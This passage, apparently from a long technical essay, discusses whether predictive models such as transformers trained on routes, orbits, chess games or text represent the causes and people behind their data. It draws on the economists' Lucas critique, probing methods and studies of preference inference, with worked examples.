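So for the random-walk model, it was a mistake to infer an incoherent map from incoherent routes. The inference looks sounder for the two models trained on shortest routes, in which only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections passed the same nine-in-ten test. Although neither had much of a map, both encoded the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns. The model trained on the least purposeful routes had the best map. People seldom wander at random, so this is a problem for anyone hoping that human data will teach a predictor about its sources.

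Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked the same question about planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences, each recording the positions of planets around a sun. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. All the orbits came from Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

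$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

A physicist who knew this law would need very few examples to work out the forces on a new planet. The researchers therefore trained the model a little further to output forces, giving it 1 per cent of the true values for our own solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's answers in each of five samples, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance.

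Such a predictor may instead learn what it needs to predict the next item and lose some of the rest, as Othello models did. When Vafa and colleagues trained these models further to reconstruct the board, the models often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The small transformers that tracked belief states kept more, so how much a network retains beyond what it needs to predict the next item seems to depend on the task and the data.

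Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure with planets to how the data was encoded. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates, added noise during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the model could use. The model forecast better with 100 positions than with two. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With two, probes recovered the forces better than the dimensions of the orbit, and the fit for forces rose to about 0.999.

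A sceptic can say that a predictor misses the cause of its data without calling it a collection of unrelated tricks. Johannes Kepler, for example, described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. An ellipse is a compact and coherent description that fits every orbit in the data. It would fail if a passing star disturbed the planet, but the training data included no such case, and training for accurate forecasts favoured the ellipse.

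The taxi and planet experiments didn't involve anyone's beliefs or aims, since a computer chose the routes and simulated gravity moved the planets. They are evidence against inferring knowledge of causes from accurate prediction in general, but it is hard to say how much they count against the claim that predictors model people. Useful knowledge of people might be easier to learn, because even a vague idea of a writer's politics can slightly improve many predictions, while a street map is of little use unless nearly every street is right. But a description of someone's habits can also fit their past behaviour without capturing their beliefs or aims, much as an ellipse can fit an orbit without describing gravity. Critics of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, have a related worry.

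### Different minds behind the same actions

Even a predictor that tried to infer the mind behind a person's actions might find that several minds fit. Suppose two chess players, Ana and Ben, keep receiving draw offers in similar positions, where playing on always ends in a win or a loss. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player who values a draw at $v$ and puts the chance of winning at $w$ accepts when $v > w$. Ana puts her chance at 0.4 and values a draw at 0.5. Ben puts his chance at 0.6, but he hates losing and values a draw at 0.7. Both accept every offer, so their records are identical.

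Then a coach convinces both of them that the chance of winning from such positions is 0.6. Ana starts to play on, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, while Ben keeps accepting. A forecaster who knew only their past decisions would have no reason to expect this difference.

More varied records would help. If Ana and Ben had also received offers in positions where everyone knows the odds, the point at which each began to refuse would have revealed how much each values a draw. This method assumes that players choose whatever they think is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They treat a person's decision rule $D$ as the joint product of goals $R$ and a planner $P$, meaning the person's way of turning goals into actions, which may be faulty:

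$$D = P(R).$$

Even an observer who knew $D$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, could not recover $P$ and $R$ from it. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended may want to win and be playing badly, or may want to lose and be playing well. Any decision rule is compatible with a perfectly rational person whose only goal is to follow it, a perfectly perverse person who has the opposite goal, and a person who has no goals and follows it by reflex.

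These explanations seem contrived, and it is tempting to dismiss them in favour of the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result blocks this. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The true planner and goals together produce $D$, so a program for them cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for $D$. The contrived pairs need hardly anything beyond $D$ itself. Hence

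$$K(\text{contrived pair}) \le K(D) + c \le K(\text{true pair}) + c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that do not depend on the person. Simplicity can favour the truth by at most a fixed amount, and it may favour a contrived pair. To get further, an observer has to assume something about people, such as that chess players usually want to win, and observation of their behaviour alone cannot supply the assumption.

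This ambiguity does not affect forecasts, because all the pairs imply the same action in every situation. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer people's aims from a successful predictor, because a network could represent a person's decision rule perfectly and still be consistent with different accounts of what the person wants.

In practice, observers have only a record of an agent's actions under past conditions, not the complete decision rule. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far such a record determines what the agent will do under new conditions. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any agent that meets its assumptions. These are that the agent takes whichever action it expects to turn out best, that it is right about the effects of its actions under the old conditions, and that the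 observer can see how well each action turned out by the agent's own standard.

Their main example is an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 60 per cent of patients and B for 40 per cent, so the agent prescribes A. Now every patient begins to take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at a certain level. Before this, 40 per cent of patients had that level anyway. A would work for all of them and B for half. For the other 60 per cent, the record does not show what either treatment would do at the new level. A's success rate could therefore be anything from 40 per cent, if it helped none of these patients, to 100 per cent, if it helped them all. For B the range is 20 to 80 per cent. Consistently with the record, the agent might believe that A is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so it might prescribe either treatment.

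In general, let $z$ be the new circumstance and $Y = 1$ a success. If someone imposes $z$ on every case, the success rate $s_a$ of action $a$ must satisfy

$$P_a(Y=1, z) \;\le\; s_a \;\le\; P_a(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_a(z),$$

where $P_a$ denotes probabilities under the old conditions when the agent takes action $a$. The gap between the two limits is $1 - P_a(z)$, the share of past cases in which the circumstance did not occur. An observer can rule out an action if its upper limit is below another action's lower limit. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone permits nothing stronger here. Whenever the limits leave a choice open, two different sets of beliefs fit the whole record and recommend different actions.

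The same formula shows when prediction succeeds. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients had already had the new blood pressure level. Suppose also that 80 per cent of all patients had been at that level and would be cured by A, while 30 per cent had been at that level and would be cured by B. A's success rate would then lie between 80 and 90 per cent, and B's between 30 and 40. The agent would choose A whatever it believed about the other 10 per cent of patients. An observer can therefore sometimes predict an agent's choice under new conditions without knowing all its beliefs.

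Records from several environments narrow the limits further, as does knowing what causes what, while weaker assumptions widen them. In the original example, A's possible advantage ran from −40 to +80 points. The range becomes −55 to +88 if the agent's beliefs about the old conditions can be slightly wrong, and −64 to +82 if the observer sees only a close substitute for the outcome the agent cares about. If the observer has no idea how the substitute relates to that outcome, the range is −100 to +100, which rules out nothing. The record also rules out nothing when the agent learns of a change and the observer knows nothing about the nature of that change.

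The limits will usually be wider for people than for the ideal agent, because people often misjudge the consequences of their actions and observers seldom know what standard people use to judge the results. The calculation also uses only choices and their outcomes. Written records include people's explanations as well, and an observer who trusts these can rule out some of the beliefs that actions leave open.

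## The economists' view: accurate forecasts can fail when policy changes

Economists faced this problem long before language models existed. Governments wanted to know what a new tax or interest-rate rule would do, but they had records only from years under the old one. Economists realized that forecasts could be accurate for decades and still mislead a government about a new policy.

### From car throttles to the Phillips curve

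In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to illustrate how an accurate relation can fail. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can work out how its top speed depends on the position of the pedal. That relation is enough for driving, but it doesn't show how the engine works, and it may stop holding as soon as some part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and heat would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation more *autonomous* the more such changes it survives, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. He also noticed that economic data often fit simpler relations than theory suggests, which tempts researchers to discard the parts of a theory that would have explained why those relations later failed.

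Jacob Marschak worked at the Cowles Commission, a research group that shaped early econometrics. He asked what a forecaster would need to know to predict the effects of a policy that nobody had tried. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) recounts his 1953 example of a tax on a product that had never been taxed. An economist could predict the effects of an old tax from what happened last time, but for a new one needs to know separately how buyers and sellers respond to prices. Suppose that buyers want $100 - P$ units at price $P$ and sellers offer $P$ units, so the price without a tax is 50. Under a 20 per cent tax, buyers pay $1.2P$ when sellers receive $P$. Solving $100 - 1.2P = P$ shows that sellers receive about 45.5 and buyers pay about 54.5.

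The calculation relies on buyers treating the tax like the price rises they have experienced before. Heckman points out that if a government introduced random taxes into an economy that had never had such uncertainty, past data would be no use for predicting the effects.

The best-known dispute was about inflation. In 1958 A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data from 1861 to 1913, which showed wages rising faster when unemployment was low, and found that data from later decades lay close to it. Many economists came to think such curves showed that governments could choose to accept more inflation in return for more jobs. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, notes that Phillips called his conclusions tentative, and cites the historian James Forder, who argues that the story that the profession believed in this choice was constructed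 later. But according to Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the large forecasting models of the time did imply a lasting trade-off. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off could not last, because people would come to expect the higher inflation.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas's 1976 paper generalised this objection. A forecasting model of an economy summarises decisions that people make as well as they can in their circumstances. The best decision depends on what policy they expect, so a change of policy will change the relations the model describes.

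Forecasters at the time described the economy with an equation of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ stands for policy variables such as tax rates, $\varepsilon$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, they inserted a new path for $x$ and left $\theta$ alone. Lucas replaced $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule that the government follows. A new rule changes $x$, but it also changes $\theta$, and the usual simulations missed the second effect.

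Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve. Forecasters kept their models accurate by re-estimating them often and by adjusting a constant after a run of errors in the same direction. This works as long as $\theta$ drifts slowly, but it doesn't show how $\theta$ would change under an untried policy. Lucas therefore held that the features that make short-term forecasts good are irrelevant to evaluating policy.

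His account of the Phillips curve shows how a stable pattern can disappear when a government tries to use it. Each producer sees the price of its own product immediately, but not the general level of prices. A higher price may mean that demand for this product has risen, in which case it pays to produce more, or that all prices are rising, in which case it doesn't. Producers can only judge from experience which is more likely. Lucas showed that total output then follows

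$$y_t = c\,(g_t - \bar g), \qquad c = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $y_t$ is output relative to its trend, $g_t$ is inflation, $\bar g$ is the inflation people expect, and $\beta$ measures how strongly producers respond when they think the price of their own product has risen relative to other prices. The variance $\tau^2$ measures how much individual prices move relative to the general price level, and $\sigma^2$ measures how unpredictable that level is.

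Suppose that $c = 0.5$ and people are used to inflation of 2 per cent. In the records, output is 1 per cent above trend in years when inflation happens to be 4 per cent. If a government aims for 4 per cent every year, it will get the extra output only until people expect that rate, and then output will return to trend. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, the slope $c$ falls too, for example from half of $\beta$ when $\sigma^2$ equals $\tau^2$ to a quarter of $\beta$ when $\sigma^2$ is three times $\tau^2$.

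Another of Lucas's examples shows how large the error can be. Governments sometimes give firms a tax credit for buying equipment, to encourage investment during a slump. An influential study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect as if firms expected such a credit to be permanent. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, and financing costs firms 14 per cent a year. Without a credit, using the machine for a year costs $114 - 85 = 29$. With a permanent credit of 10 per cent, the firm pays 90, but the used machine also sells for 10 per cent less, because its next buyer could get the credit on a new one. The year's use then costs $102.6 - 76.5 = 26.1$, so the credit saves the firm only 2.9.

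Now suppose the credit is available every other year. In a year with the credit, the firm buys at 90 and the used machine keeps its full value of 85, so the cost is 17.6. In a year without it, the firm pays full price and the used machine is worth only 76.5, so the cost is 37.5. The difference of 19.9 is about seven times the saving from a permanent credit, so firms have a strong reason to wait for a year with the credit. Lucas also considers a more realistic case, in which the credit is off for five years on average and on for one. The effect is still about 4.5 times as large as that of a permanent credit.

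Lucas's proposed remedy works only if forecasters know what people believe about the policy, which is most likely when the government follows a rule that everybody understands. Lucas thought that no model could ever forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced government decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence".

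### A model of prices and money

A model small enough to solve by hand makes the argument exact. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, adapts one from Phillip Cagan's work on hyperinflation. In a simplified form, it is

$$p_t = a\,E_t[p_{t+1}] + m_t, \qquad m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the price level and $m_t$ the money supply, both in logarithms and measured from their normal values. $E_t[p_{t+1}]$ is the price level people expect for next month, and $a$ measures how strongly that expectation affects prices today. The central bank's policy is $\mu$. When $\mu$ is close to 1, an increase in money lasts a long time, and when it is close to 0, the bank soon reverses the increase.

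To solve the model, suppose that prices are proportional to money, so that $p_t = k\,m_t$. People who know the bank's rule expect money to be $\mu m_t$ next month and therefore expect a price of $k\mu m_t$. Putting this into the first equation gives $k = ak\mu + 1$, and so

$$p_t = \frac{m_t}{1 - a\mu}.$$

Let $a = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.9$. A forecaster who fits a line to the data will get a perfect fit with a coefficient of $1/0.55 = 1.82$. Then the bank changes its policy to $\mu = 0.2$. The true coefficient falls to $1/0.9 = 1.11$, because people no longer expect an increase in money to last, and the old forecast overstates the response of prices by about 64 per cent. As with the recordings of the mouse, more data from before the change would not have helped. Knowing exactly how much money there would be each month would not have helped either, because the forecaster would still multiply it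 by the old coefficient.

The old data could, however, have come from people who don't look ahead. If people always expect, out of habit, that next month's price will be 1.64 times this month's money, then prices are $0.5 \times 1.64 + 1 = 1.82$ times money, just as before. When the bank changes its policy, they keep the same habit, so the simple forecast stays correct and the economist who predicted 1.11 is wrong. Thomas Sargent made a related point in 1976. He showed that two forecasting equations can fit equally well under the current policy even though only one of them would stay accurate if the policy changed. Vansteenberghe treats this point as central to the subject.

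Real people may keep their old expectation out of habit for a while and then revise it. Under the new policy, money next month averages only 0.2 times money today, so they would find that next month's price averages $0.2 \times 1.82 = 0.36$ times today's money. Once they expect this, the coefficient drops to $0.5 \times 0.36 + 1 = 1.18$. Another revision takes it to 1.12, and it then settles at 1.11. The old forecast would therefore work for a time after the change and fail later.

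### Learning from many policies

A predictor could avoid much of the error if its training data came from many economies with different policies. The coefficient in that data would be 1.33 where $\mu$ is 0.5, 1.54 where it is 0.7 and 1.82 where it is 0.9. In a new economy, the predictor could estimate $\mu$ from recent figures for money and choose the coefficient to match. With 24 months of data from an economy where $\mu$ is 0.2, the typical error in the estimate is about $\sqrt{(1 - 0.2^2)/24} = 0.2$. The predictor's coefficient would then usually lie between 1.00 and 1.25, which is much better than 1.82. Researchers have trained transformers on simulated economies for a similar purpose.

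Such a predictor would have learned Lucas's $\theta(\lambda)$ over a range of policies. This function describes how people's behaviour depends on their circumstances, so the predictor would have learned part of their decision rule. But this would be weak evidence that it represents anyone's expectations, since a curve relating $\mu$ to the coefficient would produce the same forecasts. The predictor might not even use $\mu$. It could divide recent prices by recent money and use the result, much as Lucas's forecasters adjusted their constants. Its forecasts would then change only after people's behaviour did.

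An announcement would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the bank credibly announces that $\mu$ will be 0.2 from tomorrow, people who look ahead change their behaviour at once, but the recent data still reflect a $\mu$ of 0.9, so a predictor that relies on those data will adjust too late. A predictor that can read the announcement and adjusts correctly before any new figures arrive has learned more about how people respond to what they know. A different kind of policy would be a harder test. If the bank instead cut the money supply whenever prices rose in the previous month, a curve relating $\mu$ to the coefficient would not cover the policy, but an economist who knows the equation for prices could solve the model again.

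### How much it matters in real economies

Lucas showed that forecasting relations can shift when policy does, but economists disagree about how far they have shifted in practice. The usual test is to find a date when the policy rule changed and check whether the relation describing the public's behaviour changed too. In the money model, the coefficient should fall from 1.82 to 1.11.

Carlo Favero and David Hendry applied a test of this kind to British data in 1992. They found a break in the behaviour of the money supply but none in the public's demand for money, although their demand equation included expected inflation. They concluded that people did not form expectations in the way the theory assumed. Farmer cites a 1995 survey by Neil Ericsson and John Irons in which many other tests gave the same result.

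Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 that the test could not detect the effect in samples as small as those economists have. Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined a similar puzzle in American data, where estimates of the central bank's rule had changed over the decades while simple forecasting equations often looked stable. Using simulated economies in which people look ahead, he found that the two results were compatible, because the policy changes had been fairly small and the forecasting equations were not very sensitive to them. In the money model, moving $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the coefficient by only 7 per cent, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Unlike Lindé, Rudebusch thought it unlikely that weak tests explained the apparent stability. He judged the critique modestly important in practice.

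*The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) gives a reason to distrust the tests. In simulations based on the historical shift in American monetary policy, the shift changed both the coefficients of the forecasting equations and the size of their unpredictable errors. Once the researchers allowed for the change in the errors, the effect Lucas described proved important. Failing to find breaks is therefore rather weak evidence that people ignore policy.

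Models built to withstand the critique have not been reliably stable either. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models with forward-looking people were less stable across policy changes than better-fitting backward-looking models. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado found that most of the parameters in a modern structural model drifted, although they are supposed to describe lasting features such as preferences and technology. If such a model misdescribes how people decide, its parameters may shift to make up for the error. According to Heckman, there was at best mixed evidence that policy changes had shifted the parameters of forecasting models. He had no doubt that the supply shocks of the 1970s had shifted them, so a forecasting failure from that decade need not be due to people's response to policy.

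The Phillips curve may be a clearer case. Its estimated slope has become flatter, and Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that successful monetary policy would produce this flattening. Suppose that strong demand raises inflation as much as before, but the central bank cools demand whenever inflation threatens to rise. The records will then contain few years with both strong demand and high inflation, and a curve fitted to them will look flat. If a government boosted demand because the curve looked flat, inflation would rise more than the curve predicted. Vansteenberghe regards this as an example of the critique, since the fitted slope changed because the policy did. But firms might have set prices in the same way throughout. A predictor can therefore be wrong about a new policy even if people's decision rules have not changed, because the old policy determined which situations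 appear in its data.

### Doubts about the theory

Farmer accepts the evidence of stability for the sake of argument and offers a different explanation. People may look ahead and forecast correctly, he suggests, in an economy where more than one path of prices is consistent with their doing so. In the money model, this can happen when $a$ is so large that $a\mu$ is no longer below 1. Expectations then affect prices so strongly that many different expectations can fulfil themselves. Rearranging the first equation gives

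$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t - m_t}{a} + w_{t+1},$$

where $w_{t+1}$ is a surprise that the money supply does not determine. The equation contains $a$ but not $\mu$, so a forecaster who uses it will notice nothing when the bank changes its policy. This shows that a stable forecast doesn't prove that people are creatures of habit. As a general explanation it has a cost, which Farmer acknowledges. In his simplest example of a market with many possible price paths, demand has to rise with price or supply has to fall with it. The theory also has to explain how people settle on one path, for which he proposes a rule that revises expectations in the light of past ones.

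Hendry's *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* attributes the failure of economic forecasts to large, unexpected shifts in, for example, the average level or growth rate of a series. Lucas's theory requires people to know at every moment how each piece of information bears on the future, and nobody can know this in a world with such shifts. Sensible people would instead use simple forecasting rules that recover quickly after a shift. If so, their behaviour might depend much less on policy details than it does in the money model, and an equation that occasionally breaks down could still be useful for judging policies.

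A more limited defence of ordinary forecasts is that many policy changes are too small for people to notice. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, call an intervention modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about the policy they live under. A central bank that normally follows $\mu = 0.9$ might tighten slightly more than usual for a month or two. People would treat this as noise, so 1.82 would remain the right coefficient.

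Staying within this limit can be hard. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) calculated what the American central bank should have done at the start of 2006 to stabilise output and inflation over the next eight quarters. One version assumed that each move would surprise the public. The recommended path required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and Kitagawa and Martinalli concede that people would be less likely to keep being surprised.

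### Forecasting a new policy from responses to news

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found an alternative to both forecasting without regard to how people decide and building an explicit theory of their decisions. In a broad class of economic models, an economist who has measured how people respond to news about current and future policy can work out the effects of a new policy rule without knowing the equations that govern their behaviour.

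The idea carries over to the money model. Today's price depends on the whole path of money that people expect:

$$p_0 = m_0 + a\,E_0[m_1] + a^2\,E_0[m_2] + \dots$$

With $a = 0.5$, news that there will be one extra unit of money next month raises today's price by 0.5. News of an extra unit in two months raises it by 0.25, and in three months by 0.125. Suppose an economist has measured these responses after past announcements but knows neither $a$ nor the equation. Under the old policy, a one-unit rise in money is followed by the path 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and today's price goes up by 1.82. Under the new policy, the path would be 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on. The economist can imitate the new policy by adding an imagined announcement to the old one. On the day of the rise, the bank says that money will be lower than under the old policy by 0.70 next month, by 0.77 the month after, and so on. Using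 the measured responses, the economist calculates that this news lowers today's price by $0.35 + 0.19 + 0.09 + \dots = 0.71$. The predicted rise is therefore $1.82 - 0.71 = 1.11$, which is correct.

In an older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, the policy surprises people again each month. Money follows the same path, but on the first day people still expect the old policy, so today's price still rises by 1.82. McKay and Wolf's method avoids this error because people expect the new path from the start.

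In general, let $x$ be the path of outcomes such as inflation after some disturbance under the old rule, and $z$ the path of the policy instrument, such as an interest rate. If $\Theta_x$ and $\Theta_z$ contain the measured responses to policy news $\nu$, the economist chooses $\nu$ so that the new rule, with coefficients $\tilde A_x$ and $\tilde A_z$, holds at every date:

$$\tilde A_x (x + \Theta_x \nu) + \tilde A_z (z + \Theta_z \nu) = 0.$$

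The proof assumes that people respond only to the path they expect the policy instrument to take, not to the reason for it, so they behave the same way whether a rule or a series of announcements produces that path. The adjusted outcomes therefore satisfy both the new rule and the unknown equations for people's behaviour. If only one set of outcomes can satisfy both, the adjusted outcomes must be the ones the new rule would produce.

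The assumption excludes some important cases, including Lucas's 1972 model, in which people have to infer from prices what policy is doing. The method also requires responses to be proportional to the size of the news, so McKay and Wolf don't recommend it for changes such as a new inflation target. In principle, it also needs evidence from a separate kind of policy news for every future period. In practice, McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of American monetary surprises, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, and chose the combination that came closest to each new rule. For a shock to investment, this worked well for several rules, including one that targeted the gap between output and its normal level, but not for a rule that kept the interest rate fixed.

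Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, accept the theorem but doubt that economists can obtain the measurements it requires. Their small example has three kinds of shock (to costs, to current policy and to expected future policy), but the data cover only inflation and the interest rate, and two series are not enough to recover three shocks without further assumptions. When they replaced a fixed interest rate with a more complicated rule, the method needed five kinds of news. They also think it plausible that monetary policy affects the economy through channels other than the interest rate, in which case the theorem would not apply. Economists can use outside evidence, such as separately constructed series of policy surprises, but Fujiwara and Pagan question the assumptions needed to use it.

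The theorem matters for all kinds of predictors. A predictor with enough evidence of how people respond to news about policy could correctly forecast the effects of some new policies without representing anyone's beliefs or aims. Without such evidence, it may fail even if it represents people's traits well, because the critique concerns people's decision rules rather than their traits.

Two hypothetical towns each have their own currency and their own version of the money model. People give less weight to future prices in the first town ($a = 0.3$) than in the second ($a = 0.6$). With $\mu = 0.9$ in both, the coefficients are 1.37 and 2.17. A predictor trained on these data could learn to tell the towns apart from a few months of prices, and a probe could recover from its activations, without error, how far-sighted each town is. When both central banks move to $\mu = 0.2$, the coefficients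 fall to 1.06 and 1.14. If the predictor keeps the old coefficients, its forecasts will be 29 per cent too high in the first town and 91 per cent too high in the second, even though it still correctly identifies which town is more far-sighted.

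## Whether predictors represent skill, politics and other traits

Traits are the easiest things about a person to look for inside a predictor, because they stay the same while evidence accumulates and because chess players, politicians and some chatbot users already have labels that can be used to train a probe. Much of the evidence that predictors represent people comes from studies of these three groups. Its quality varies, mostly because some of the labels are easy to guess without the network.

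### Skill in chess games

Karvonen's networks learned to play passable chess from next-character prediction alone. The larger one made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and took about two-thirds of the points against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo. All 100 of its games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't just replaying memorised games.

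Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, when a game contains a fair amount of evidence. The probe's average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Both errors were small because most of the games were between 1550 and 1900 Elo, so a guess near the middle was usually close. He therefore switched to the easier task of separating players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, which produced the scores of 90.5 per cent for the trained network and 69.3 per cent for the untrained one. Leaving out the players in between makes the difference between the networks easier to see, but the result no longer shows whether the trained network can tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player.

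The probes for the pieces on the board were most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and the skill probe was most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the position and some candidate moves while it separately estimates skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects. The order of the layers is consistent with this, though skill probes on the untrained networks also improved with depth, which he could not explain.

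To steer the networks, he used the average difference between strong and weak players' games. The networks played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of points won.

| Network and starting board | No steering | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
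| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, randomised | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, randomised | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Steering towards strong play hardly helped on standard boards. The average game in the training data was at 1690 Elo, above the networks' own level, so the networks may already have been playing about as well as they could. The randomised boards began with twenty random moves, which look like the work of terrible players, and the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The network apparently continued these games as terrible players would, and steering restored part of its ability.

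If unfamiliar positions alone had made the network play badly, a direction taken from ordinary games should not have multiplied its score by 2.6. So at least part of the bad play came from something like a low estimate of skill, which the probe could not show. The mixture argument predicts this for a network that infers the kind of player and continues accordingly.

It is less clear that the estimate is about a player. No one chose the 20 random moves, so "low skill" described the moves themselves. The steering direction contains everything that differs on average between strong and weak games by turn 25, perhaps including the openings and the number of pieces left. A network could produce all of these results by tracking how good the game had been so far and continuing at the same standard. Online players mostly meet opponents of similar strength, so a probe for White's rating may be measuring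 how well both sides played. Games between mismatched players would help test this, because an estimate of White's skill should not fall when Black blunders.

Points won against Stockfish also measure only indirectly whether the network models human players. A more direct test would check whether adding the direction makes the network better at predicting the moves of players rated above 2050 and worse at predicting those of players rated below 1550.

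### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An untrained network is only one of many possible floors for a probe's score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes choosing the floor according to the question, and pairing it with a *ceiling*, the best score that anything could reach from the full input. Let $T$ be the variable that the probe should predict, $O$ a set of simple features of the input, and $I$ the whole input. Then

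$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{E[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}.$$

The floor $\rho_O^2$ is the highest $R^2$ that anyone could achieve from the simple features, and the ceiling $\rho_I^2$ is the highest from the whole input. The difference between them is the *headroom*. If the probe scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

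$$U = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

A value of 0 means the probe did no better than the simple features could, and a value of 1 means it found everything the input reveals. For categories, such as weak and strong players, accuracy replaces $R^2$.

Garg illustrates the formula with transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies of one effect. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. When he moved to data in which each study was noisier, the probe's score for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The score fell because the noisier data contained less information, and the representation was as good as before. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share recovered was $0.63/0.81 = 0.78$ before the change and $0.31/0.38 = 0.82$ after it.

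Headroom can disappear because the simple features already give the answer, which raises the floor, or because the input reveals too little about the hidden variable, which lowers the ceiling. In either case, a probe's score is poor evidence about the network, whether the score is high or low.

With a floor of 69.3 per cent and a ceiling of 100 per cent, the share that the probe recovered in the chess study is $U = 21.2/30.7 = 0.69$. Neither the floor nor the ceiling is quite right. The ceiling must be below 100 per cent, because weak players sometimes play thirty good moves. In the earlier example of players who blunder on 2 or 10 per cent of their moves, a perfect observer who saw only the blunders would classify about 85 per cent of players correctly after 30 moves. Real games contain more evidence of skill than blunders alone, but not enough to classify every player correctly. A lower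 ceiling would raise $U$.

The floor, however, is probably too low. An untrained network scrambles its input, so a probe may miss patterns that are obvious in the original. A better floor would come from a classifier trained directly on the game records, using counts of moves and short move sequences. It would pick up differences in the openings that strong and weak players choose. If it reached 85 per cent, the probe's share of the headroom would fall to $5.5/15 = 0.37$.

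A stricter floor could also include the number of blunders that a chess engine finds in each game. This would change the question to whether the network represents more about players than how often they blunder. Garg therefore recommends reporting several floors of increasing strictness.

His reanalysis of the board game Othello shows how much such choices can matter. A classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored captures, which change a disc's colour, identified the state of a square with 80 per cent accuracy. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" reached only 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe on the same network reached 99 per cent, against a baseline of 81. The network did track captures, but a linear probe could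 not detect this with the original labels.

### Politicians the model has read about

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of political leaning in three open language models of about 7 billion weights. They used 552 politicians, made up of the president and the members of the American Congress of 2019 to 2021. Political scientists give each politician a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on voting records. The researchers asked each model to generate a statement by each politician, began the answer with "In 2019" and the politician's name, and recorded the model's activations.

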